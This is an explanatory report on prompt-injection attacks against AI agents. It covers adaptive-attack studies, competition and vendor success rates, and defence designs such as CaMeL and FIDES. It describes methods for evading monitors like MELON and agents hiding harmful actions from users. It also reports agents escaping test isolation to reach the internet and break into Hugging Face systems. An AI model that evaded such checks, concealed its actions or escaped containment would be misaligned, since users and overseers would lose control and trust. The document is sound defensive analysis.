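An adaptive attacker develops an attack against a particular defence while watching how it responds. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had a language model attack other models in 21 scenarios. The attacking model saw each response and could change its approach, while the defending model started afresh every round. On the first attempt, 0 to 1 per cent of attacks succeeded. Within 15 rounds, the figure was 8.3 to 19.0 per cent, with the same scenarios, models and scoring. Part of the increase comes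 from having more tries. The choice of attacker also mattered, since three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, at 8.3 and 11.1 per cent. But in one scenario they succeeded 60 per cent of the time against Opus and only 7 per cent against GPT-5.4. The number of runs was small, so the true figure for Opus could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 80 per cent. Even so, a firm choosing a model for its accounts department would learn little from an average over 21 unrelated tasks.

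### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The strongest evidence against fixed lists comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared at USENIX Security, an academic conference. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

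The researchers used four kinds of attacker. The first calculated from a model's internal numbers which changes of wording would bring the model closer to the attacker's goal, but the researchers found this method unreliable. The second was a language model that wrote attacks and was trained further on those that worked. The third was a search program that kept a pool of candidate texts and had a language model vary the better ones. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people recruited through an online competition.

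For each defence, the researchers picked the automated attack they thought most likely to work. The table gives the share of test cases in which that attack succeeded.

| Approach | Defence | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text | above 95% |
| | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 98% |
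| Training the model | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Detecting attacks | Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor | above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Using a hidden check | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 95% |

A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time against Meta SecAlign. In the same kind of test, success rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching were as low as 1 per cent.

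Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the outside text probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. Without a description of the defence, the search program reached a success rate of 76 per cent, because some attacks happened to work only in the first run. With a description, it produced attacks designed to behave differently in the two runs, and the rate rose to 95 per cent.

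On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search program succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence that withstands an automated attacker may therefore still fail against a patient person.

These results show that someone can break each defence, but give little indication of how much effort that takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. In the detector tests, the search program also received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which someone emailing the invoice assistant normally wouldn't get. The researchers still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attacks. They conclude that no experiment can prove that a defence is secure, but that trying as hard as possible to break it and failing is good evidence for it.

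### A public competition

Most of those defences were added to older or smaller models. To test the leading models themselves, the security firm Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition with a $40,000 prize fund. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advised on the scenarios and scoring. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

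Each of the 41 scenarios had a harmless request from a user and one place where the attacker could write, such as an email or a comment in a program's code. The attacker could read the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios, the attack succeeded only if the agent took that action and also hid it from the user in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent mail, and a fake marketing email gets it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

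The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2 per cent. Every model failed at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5 per cent. In the same family, Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 1.0 per cent and Haiku 4.5 had 1.3. The rate was 4.8 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 8.5 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest of all the models. Attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

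These rates count only attacks in which the model also hid the harmful action, so they understate how often models took harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 hid about a quarter of its harmful actions, so it took them at about four times the reported rate. If the invoice assistant sends a supplier's records to a stranger and tells the firm, the firm can react sooner, but the stranger still has the records.

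A model's general ability didn't reliably predict how well it resisted attacks. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85 per cent on that test, but one had almost twice the attack success rate of the other. The researchers think that a developer's training methods matter more. This is plausible, but they inferred it partly by ruling out other explanations, since they compared only 13 models and didn't vary the training themselves. Training specifically against injections evidently wasn't enough, because Meta SecAlign, which had such training, was among the open models, which were generally more vulnerable.

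Attacks also succeeded more often against agents that called tools such as email or shopping functions (4.8 per cent of attempts) than against agents that operated a computer through its screen (3.1 per cent) or coding agents (2.5 per cent). The researchers built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, so these may have resembled the models' safety training more closely than the others did.

They then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Of these, 2.5 per cent worked on Opus 4.5 and 53 per cent on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The 44 attacks in the set that had originally succeeded against Opus worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models, but none of those that had originally succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus. Collecting attacks on a weak model will therefore teach a tester little about a strong one. Some attacks needed hardly any adjustment between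 tasks. One group of 63 nearly identical texts, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message. They have good reasons, since their attackers knew more than most strangers would and the developers' separate filters were off. But the rates exclude harmful actions that the agent disclosed, and more skilled participants might have succeeded more often. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity. Most models also ran with step-by-step reasoning disabled, though some firms would enable it.

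Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models. Developers have also begun using it before they release models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a Gray Swan injection test and a public bug bounty among the outside evaluations of its first open model.

### The rates that developers publish

Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it issues with new models, give attack success rates by setting and number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2 per cent of cases with one attempt and in 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

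Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan, the UK institute and CAISI, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely, and it replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had become too good to tell apart. It is therefore useful for comparing models, but its attacks are still a fixed list, though a far better one than most. After the competition, Gray Swan also gave each developer the attacks on its own models. A developer that trained on them would do better on similar tests, but a new attacker might still get through.

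An attack's chance of success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on the earlier Opus 4.6 failed when the model worked in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface instead, 17.8 per cent of first attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. The invoice firm could learn little from these results about an assistant that reads email and calls a ledger.

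Safeguards helped much more in a browser. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports results for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. With the model's extended reasoning on, 31.5 per cent of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. With extended reasoning off and safeguards on, none succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. A firm that builds its own agent on the model should check whether those safeguards are included.

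The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The headline overstates the result. Opus 4.8 had already reached zero in one configuration, and on a different benchmark Opus 5 still failed 2.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what users will meet, the true failure rate could still be about 2 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

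OpenAI's published injection tests have been narrower. According to VentureBeat, its card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, covered known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the later GPT-5.6 card reported low failure rates for injections typed into the chat. It reported higher rates for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, which the invoice assistant is exposed to every morning.

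OpenAI tests its Atlas browser with an adaptive attacker, a model trained by reinforcement learning to find attacks that work. The model can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. It can then revise the draft and try again several times before settling on an attack. OpenAI says the model can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

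This is the right kind of test, and OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning. Retraining the agent on the attacks it finds is also more promising than training it on an old list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, the only training that gave meaningful protection generated new attacks as it went along. OpenAI's post shows that the attacker finds real flaws and that OpenAI acts on them. But it gives no success rates from before or after the retraining, so readers can't tell how often a new attack would succeed against the repaired agent.

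### What happens after a hundred attempts

A success rate of 1 per cent sounds low. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* gives that figure for Anthropic's tests with an adaptive attacker, and describes it as a meaningful risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

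If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). The chance reaches 50 per cent after 69 attempts, and an email costs almost nothing to send.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. The table compares Anthropic's reported rates with the rates the formula predicts from the first attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures are from a Gray Swan test with very strong attacks, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

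| Model and test | First attempt | Number of attempts | Reported | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

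The reported rates are all lower than the predictions, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10 per cent of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the rest. The average is still 1 per cent. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in the weak one and nowhere else, so the overall rate is about 10 per cent instead of 63. This lower rate should not reassure the firm, which has only one invoice assistant. If its setup resembles the weak scenario, a persistent attacker will almost certainly get in.

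Attacks succeed more often when the attacker learns from failure. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, a first-attempt success rate of 1 per cent would have risen to about 14 per cent over 15 rounds if each round were independent. The highest rate they measured was 19.0 per cent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's simulated email attacks also succeeded far more often once the attacker could revise them.

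The defender may also react. A clerk who notices three strange messages from one sender can block the fourth, and a developer can retrain the model. The formula doesn't account for either response. It is useful for showing why 1 per cent shouldn't be read as "almost never", but the firm can't use it alone to estimate how likely a break-in is this year. That also depends on how many people try, how hard they try and whether anyone is watching for attacks.

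### Is 99 per cent a failing grade?

Willison holds that blocking 99 per cent of attacks is a failing grade in security. A spam filter that stops 99 per cent of junk mail is good because the rest is only a nuisance, but an attacker looks for whatever gets through and then reuses it.

A lower success rate still means that attackers need more attempts on average, which gives defenders more time to notice them. OpenAI describes its aim for Atlas as continuously raising "the cost of exploitation". Suppose a firm's monitoring catches a sender after 20 failed emails. If each email has an 8.5 per cent chance of success, the attacker has about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding within the first 20. At 0.5 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but the difference is large enough to matter to a firm that can recover from an occasional leak.

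This argument holds only if the firm can see the failed attempts, and it can't if the thief practises on a copy of the assistant. When Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models and replayed each one on the same model, at least half worked again. If the thief's copy is close enough to the real assistant, his first email to the firm could have an even chance of success, with no earlier failures to raise the alarm. The low success rate would still have made his preparation longer. But in the competition, extra effort kept producing successes at a fairly steady pace against every model.

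Willison's standard therefore seems right for a payment to a thief's account, which the firm can't accept even once and can prevent by other means. It is too strict for a mistake such as giving a supplier the wrong payment date, which the firm can correct and apologise for. For that kind of harm, cutting the rate from 8.5 to 0.5 per cent is worth paying for.

### The price of a lower rate

Defences can also slow an agent down or stop it doing its job. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 41 papers on defences and judged that 34 of the methods couldn't support tasks in which an agent has to decide what to do from what it reads. Existing benchmarks didn't reveal this because their user requests specified everything the agent needed to do, so a defence could ignore all outside text and still score well for usefulness.

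The researchers built a benchmark called AgentPI to include the missing tasks. In some, the agent copies a value from a document into a tool call, chooses between two actions based on what it finds, or compares several figures before acting. In others, the user tells it to follow the instructions in a file. They tested eight defences with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The table shows the cost of four of them on a scale where an undefended agent is 100.

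| Defence | How it works | Time | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | Marks where outside text begins and ends | 94 | 97 |
| Task Shield | Has another model check that each action serves the user's request | 311 | 178 |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time and compares the tool calls | 192 | 213 |
| Progent | Enforces rules about which tool calls the agent may make | 79 | 104 |

Progent seems to save time, but partly by refusing early. With no attack present, the agent's score for completing its tasks fell below 0.3 out of 1. Delimiters and the other prompt changes left the agent about as useful as before but hardly protected it. None of the eight defences was secure, useful and fast at once.

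Progent and MELON almost eliminated attacks that made the agent call a tool the user hadn't asked for. They did little against attacks that changed a value inside a permitted call, such as the account number for a payment, or that used false information to lead the agent to a wrong choice or calculation. GPT-4o-mini, the model tested, is old and weak by current standards, so newer models might well resist more of these attacks. But Mellafe Zuvic's check on account numbers showed that the defences' weakness against them doesn't depend only on the model.

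For the invoice assistant, a defence that slows the work is less of a problem than one that makes the assistant refuse requests. The clerk asks for the work in the morning and releases payments in the afternoon, so a batch that takes three times as long may do no harm. If the assistant refused most suppliers' requests, the clerk would have to answer them by hand, and the firm would soon be tempted to switch the defence off.

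## Designs that limit what an injected agent can do

A firm that can't stop every hostile email from misleading its assistant can still limit what a misled assistant can do. These limits can rule out some harms completely, but they usually make the assistant less useful.

### Removing one of three powers

The simplest rules limit only which powers an agent has at the same time. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal data. The invoice assistant has all three because it can read the ledger, read suppliers' emails and send replies. The firm can make the theft impossible by removing any one of them.

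An agent can end up with this set of abilities by accident. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes. When users combine tools from several companies, the combination can be dangerous even if each tool is safe on its own, and Willison points out that no vendor can fix that for them.

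The trifecta describes theft, so it doesn't flag an agent that reads strangers' email and enters payments but has no secrets to lose. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case by defining the three properties more broadly:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

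Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these three properties within a session. An agent that needs all three shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person's approval of its actions.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like the firm's. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. For the invoice assistant, only the restriction on sending is practical, because the suppliers are the untrusted senders and the assistant can't answer them without the ledger. But a list of trusted recipients isn't enough, because whether a recipient is acceptable depends on what the message contains. Every supplier would be on the list, and a dishonest one could still ask for a competitor's invoices.

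Meta doesn't claim that its rule prevents lesser harms, such as false information in an answer. The rule allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens internal systems.

David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This rule also takes effect during a session. If the assistant opens one supplier's email and then another's, it should presumably keep only the privileges that both suppliers have, which for invoices means almost none. Anything that needs the clerk's authority therefore has to be settled before the assistant opens the first email.

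### Deciding before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model, so each design deliberately rules out some tasks the agent could otherwise do. The table shows how the invoice assistant might use these designs.

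| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What a hostile email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model turns the clerk's request into one of a few fixed commands and never sees the results | Nothing to the model, which reads no email |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before opening any mail, and software allows no others | Change the details of a planned call |
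| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each email and returns only a number or a yes or no | Get that one email misjudged |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads the mail | Corrupt what the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Corrupt the values that pass through the program |
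| Context minimisation | Software turns the email into a ledger query, then deletes the email before the model writes its answer | Affect the query, but not the writing of the answer |

A fixed list of tool calls gives limited protection, because an injection can still change the details of each call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that commits to two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. An injection could still get it to find confidential files and move them to a public drive. The invoice leak similarly needed a ledger search and then a reply, and a plan for answering a supplier would contain both. To stop the leak, software has to check the details of each call as well as the choice of tool.

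Map-reduce gives much better protection where the task allows it. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices among some files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it contains an invoice. An attacker can make the model count a hostile file as an invoice, but could have achieved the same result by supplying a real invoice.

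### From two models to CaMeL

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in April 2023. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. When it needs something from an email, it sends the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software stores the answer under a name such as "summary 1", and the privileged model can have summary 1 displayed or sent without reading it.

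This stops an email from adding new steps, but it leaves a gap that Willison says he hadn't noticed (*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, it may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without detecting the substitution.

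CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, closes the gap by tracking where every value came from. Suppose the clerk asks the invoice assistant to send this morning's first correspondent the invoice he wants. The privileged model sees only that request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

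```
mail    = read_message(1)
number  = quarantined_model("Which invoice does the sender want?",
                            mail, type = integer)
invoice = look_up_invoice(number)
send_reply(to = mail.sender, attachment = invoice)
```

A special interpreter runs the program line by line and labels the values. The label on `mail` records that it came from outside. The interpreter gives `number` the same label, because the quarantined model derived it from the email. The label on `invoice` also lists who may read it, here the firm and the supplier named on the invoice.

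Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy the firm wrote. A sensible policy for `send_reply` would require the recipient to be on the list of permitted readers for everything in the message. The software would have to match recipients to suppliers using addresses already in the ledger, since anyone can put a supplier's name in an email.

The stranger's message includes an instruction to collect another supplier's invoices. Only the quarantined model receives that instruction, and it can't search the ledger and can return only a whole number. The stranger may get it to return the number of somebody else's invoice, and the ledger lookup will then return that invoice. But the stranger isn't one of the invoice's permitted readers, so the interpreter blocks the reply or requests the clerk's approval.

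A payment program could take the account number from the ledger and the amount from the supplier's emailed invoice. The policy would reject any account number labeled as coming from an email. It couldn't reject every amount from an email, because then the assistant could never prepare a payment.

### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. One is control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan. Let *u* be the user's request, *e* the tool descriptions, and *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*k*</sub> the results so far, including the quarantined model's answers. Then

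next tool call = π<sub>*u*,*e*</sub>(*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*k*</sub>)

where π is the program that the privileged model wrote from *u* and *e* alone. A hostile email can change the results and so affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't write a new branch. The other part of the guarantee is that the interpreter checks every tool call against the policy.

Together these make the best case that a deployer can eliminate a particular harm while the model stays vulnerable. Even if an attacker dictates every answer the quarantined model gives, and so can choose any invoice number, the policy prevents him from receiving another supplier's invoice. The argument covers every possible email, including attacks nobody has invented yet, just as the argument for parameterised queries covers every possible string. It doesn't depend on a success rate, so a better attacker doesn't weaken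 it.

CaMeL's protection depends on several assumptions. The clerk's request has to be free of hostile text, which it may not be if the clerk pastes in part of an email. The labels have to be correct when data first enters the system, and the interpreter has to work properly. The policy also has to forbid the harm in question, since CaMeL protects only the plan if the policy is empty.

The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with one agent that queried a database, another that sent notifications, and a third that coordinated them. All three used CaMeL with an empty policy and ran on GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, a workplace chat service. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and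 the coordinator followed their plans exactly, but the coordinator's request to the notification agent included the summary, which still contained the planted instruction. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its privileged model wrote a program that also sent the email.

A fixed list of permitted recipients would have stopped that email, but the label showing where the text came from had still been lost between agents. The researchers' repair sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the values. In their tests on five models, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with the repair. The firm would need something similar if it gave email and payments to different agents and let one brief the other in prose.

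### Tracking readers and sources

CaMeL uses information-flow control, which labels data by origin and sensitivity and blocks actions that would combine or send it in ways that break a rule. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that also uses this method. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats both designs as implementations of Willison's dual-model pattern.

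In FIDES, each value has a label with two parts. One records whether the value is trusted, and the other can list its permitted readers. If the agent combines two values, the result is trusted only if both were, and

readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

so only people allowed to read both may read the result. Suppose the assistant has opened one invoice that the firm and Supplier A may read, and another that the firm and Supplier B may read. A text based on both has only the firm as a permitted reader, so the software won't send it to either supplier. This works even if the model mixed up the records by mistake and nobody attacked it.

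Costa and colleagues combine two rules. A tool call with serious consequences may go ahead only if the decision to make it, and all its details, come from trusted data. Information may leave only through a channel whose readers are all permitted to see it. With the second rule alone, an email could still cause an unwanted action, but that action couldn't disclose anything to the wrong person. The firm can relax the first rule for particular details, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted message text.

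A language model mixes everything it reads, so if one email in its context is untrusted, the software has to treat everything the model does afterwards as untrusted. Soon the agent can't do anything important. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies this "label explosion" as an open research problem. FIDES postpones label explosion by hiding a tool's result from the planning model whenever reading it would change the label on the model's context. The model receives a variable name instead, which it can pass to another tool.

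Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on the hidden text. FIDES can then get an answer from a quarantined model in a restricted form, such as yes or no. For example, a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar entry if one requests a meeting. The planning model receives only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and guests into a variable, and the calendar tool receives the variable. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice from a list of *k* items carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits, which is too little to contain an instruction.

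Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its rules switched on. With the rules off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because nothing prevented the planning model from opening the hidden text. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed without attacks.

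| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Many of the failures were intentional, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. Others came from model errors, such as confusing the names of variables. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41. The researchers didn't include the restricted answers in these tests, so the results don't show how well that mechanism works in practice.

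Costa and colleagues deliberately accept a gap in the guarantee. FIDES blocks direct transfers of secret data, but an observer may still learn something from which actions the agent takes. Suppose a supplier asked about a series of invoice numbers, and the agent apologized for numbers that didn't exist but didn't reply about numbers belonging to others. The supplier could then work out roughly how many invoices the firm receives. Closing this gap would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent has read private data.

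### What the protection costs

Independent tests confirm that CaMeL stops most attacks, but also show how large its drawbacks can be. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with 15 open models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. They used the CaMeL researchers' code and policies.

| Average over 15 models | Undefended | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | 2,322 | 20 |
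| Tasks completed without an attack | 59.4% | 24.9% |
| Tokens used per task | 28,000 | 93,700 |

Small models often can't write a program that runs. One failed to produce a working program in 68 per cent of cases, and repeated attempts to fix the code used many of the extra tokens. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the failure rate fell from 22.9 per cent in the smallest model to 3.3 per cent in the largest. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones. The results for small models are therefore a poor guide to how much usefulness a firm would lose with a leading model, though they matter to a firm that wants to run the assistant on its own computers.

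In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL cut the success rate of a set of newly written attacks from 17.5 to 2.5 per cent, but scored only 27.5 per cent on task completion. PromptArmor, which lacks CaMeL's guarantee, let through 7.5 per cent of the attacks and scored 90 per cent on task completion. CaMeL's guarantee covers only what the policy forbids, so an attack can count as a success in such tests without breaking it. PromptArmor would probably be the better choice where the firm can repair the harm cheaply.

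The extra computing varies with the task. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL with GPT-4o needed 2.82 times the usual input tokens and 2.73 times the usual output tokens on the median AgentDojo task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports larger differences for agents that operate a computer through its screen. For 17 tasks, with up to five tries at each, CaMeL cost $5.40 and FIDES cost $76.07, because FIDES used about 17 times as many input tokens.

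### Harm through permitted channels

Even under a correct policy, an attacker can do anything the policy permits, such as inflate the amount on an invoice, because no label shows that a figure is false. The firm could check the amount against a purchase order, but the order may be wrong, and some bills don't have one.

Free text is harder to check than an amount. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that drafts replies to email. Even if an incoming message can't change the assistant's plan, it can get the quarantined model to hide confidential information in the draft using characters that don't appear on the screen. It can also get the model to write to one of the user's colleagues, asking him to approve something or ignore a warning. Reader labels would stop the confidential data from going to an outsider, but they wouldn't stop the misleading request, because the colleague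 may be entitled to see everything in it.

Summaries have the same weakness. An email may get the quarantined model to return an empty summary or leave out a supplier's complaint, and FIDES will deliver the result as planned. Costa and colleagues didn't count such attacks as real injections. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but they ruled these out after inspecting them. They excluded, among other cases, actions that the policy allowed and attacks that altered a text without changing the plan or leaking anything. That is fair for a test of the policy, but the clerk who relies on the summary may still be misled.

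Restricting the answer to yes or no doesn't always help either, because a single bit may be all the attacker needs. If the quarantined model decides whether an email proves that the goods arrived, the supplier needs only a false yes. Costa and colleagues argue correctly that a yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection, but the firm also has to consider what action the answer triggers. The firm can safely let an email determine whether the agent answers a query or passes it to the clerk, but shouldn't let an email alone determine whether the agent makes a payment.

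Some tasks can't be planned in advance. If the clerk asks the assistant to handle whatever a supplier's email raises, the steps depend on the email. The program can include a branch for each common request, which limits an attacker to choosing among those branches. It has to send any other request to the clerk. This restriction is a relatively minor inconvenience for an accounts department, since most suppliers ask for the same few things, but it would make a general assistant far less useful.

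### Wrong rules and unguarded exits

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A small trusted part of the system should check every request the model makes. The hard part is then getting the rules and the software that enforces them right.

A firm may want its assistant never to share sensitive data, but software can't enforce that rule until someone defines "sensitive" for each record and recipient. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, which has a model write the rules, and 676 attacks succeeded, compared with 20 for CaMeL using policies its designers wrote. Progent's generated rules were also too strict, blocking between a quarter and three-quarters of the changes that the agents tried to make while under attack. Writing rules by hand is also hard. Willison worries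 about any system that expects ordinary users to maintain security policies, since he still struggles with them after two decades of working on software security.

Xu and colleagues' own design, CapLite, uses simple rules instead of written policies. The rules identify from the tool descriptions which details of an action matter, such as recipients and amounts, and the action may go ahead only if the user stated each of them exactly in the request. No attack succeeded against CapLite in the 13,935 cases, and it used fewer tokens than an undefended agent. It completed 28.1 per cent of tasks when there was no attack, slightly more than CaMeL. But the clerk's morning request doesn't include a supplier, invoice or amount, so CapLite would have to ask the clerk about every reply and every payment.

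A rule can also cover most of the ways an agent could send data out but miss one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but it ran `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable, without approval. An instruction hidden in a code file could get the agent to read secret keys and ping an address that contained them. Looking up that address sent the keys to an attacker's server. The invoice assistant's payment tool may have a similar gap. If the bank passes a payment's reference line on to the payee, a policy that covers only email would let the assistant use that line to send one supplier's figures to another.

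Critics object that capable models will find such gaps themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in supposedly isolated test runs used a shared service for downloading software packages to message one another and reach the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no outside attacker directing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the incident shows incomplete enforcement, not that containment is impossible. The package service could make requests that nobody checked. This reading is reasonable, although anyone could say the same after any escape. The argument is stronger for the invoice assistant, whose four tools a developer can examine one by one, than for a system that runs any code its model writes.

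### Current products

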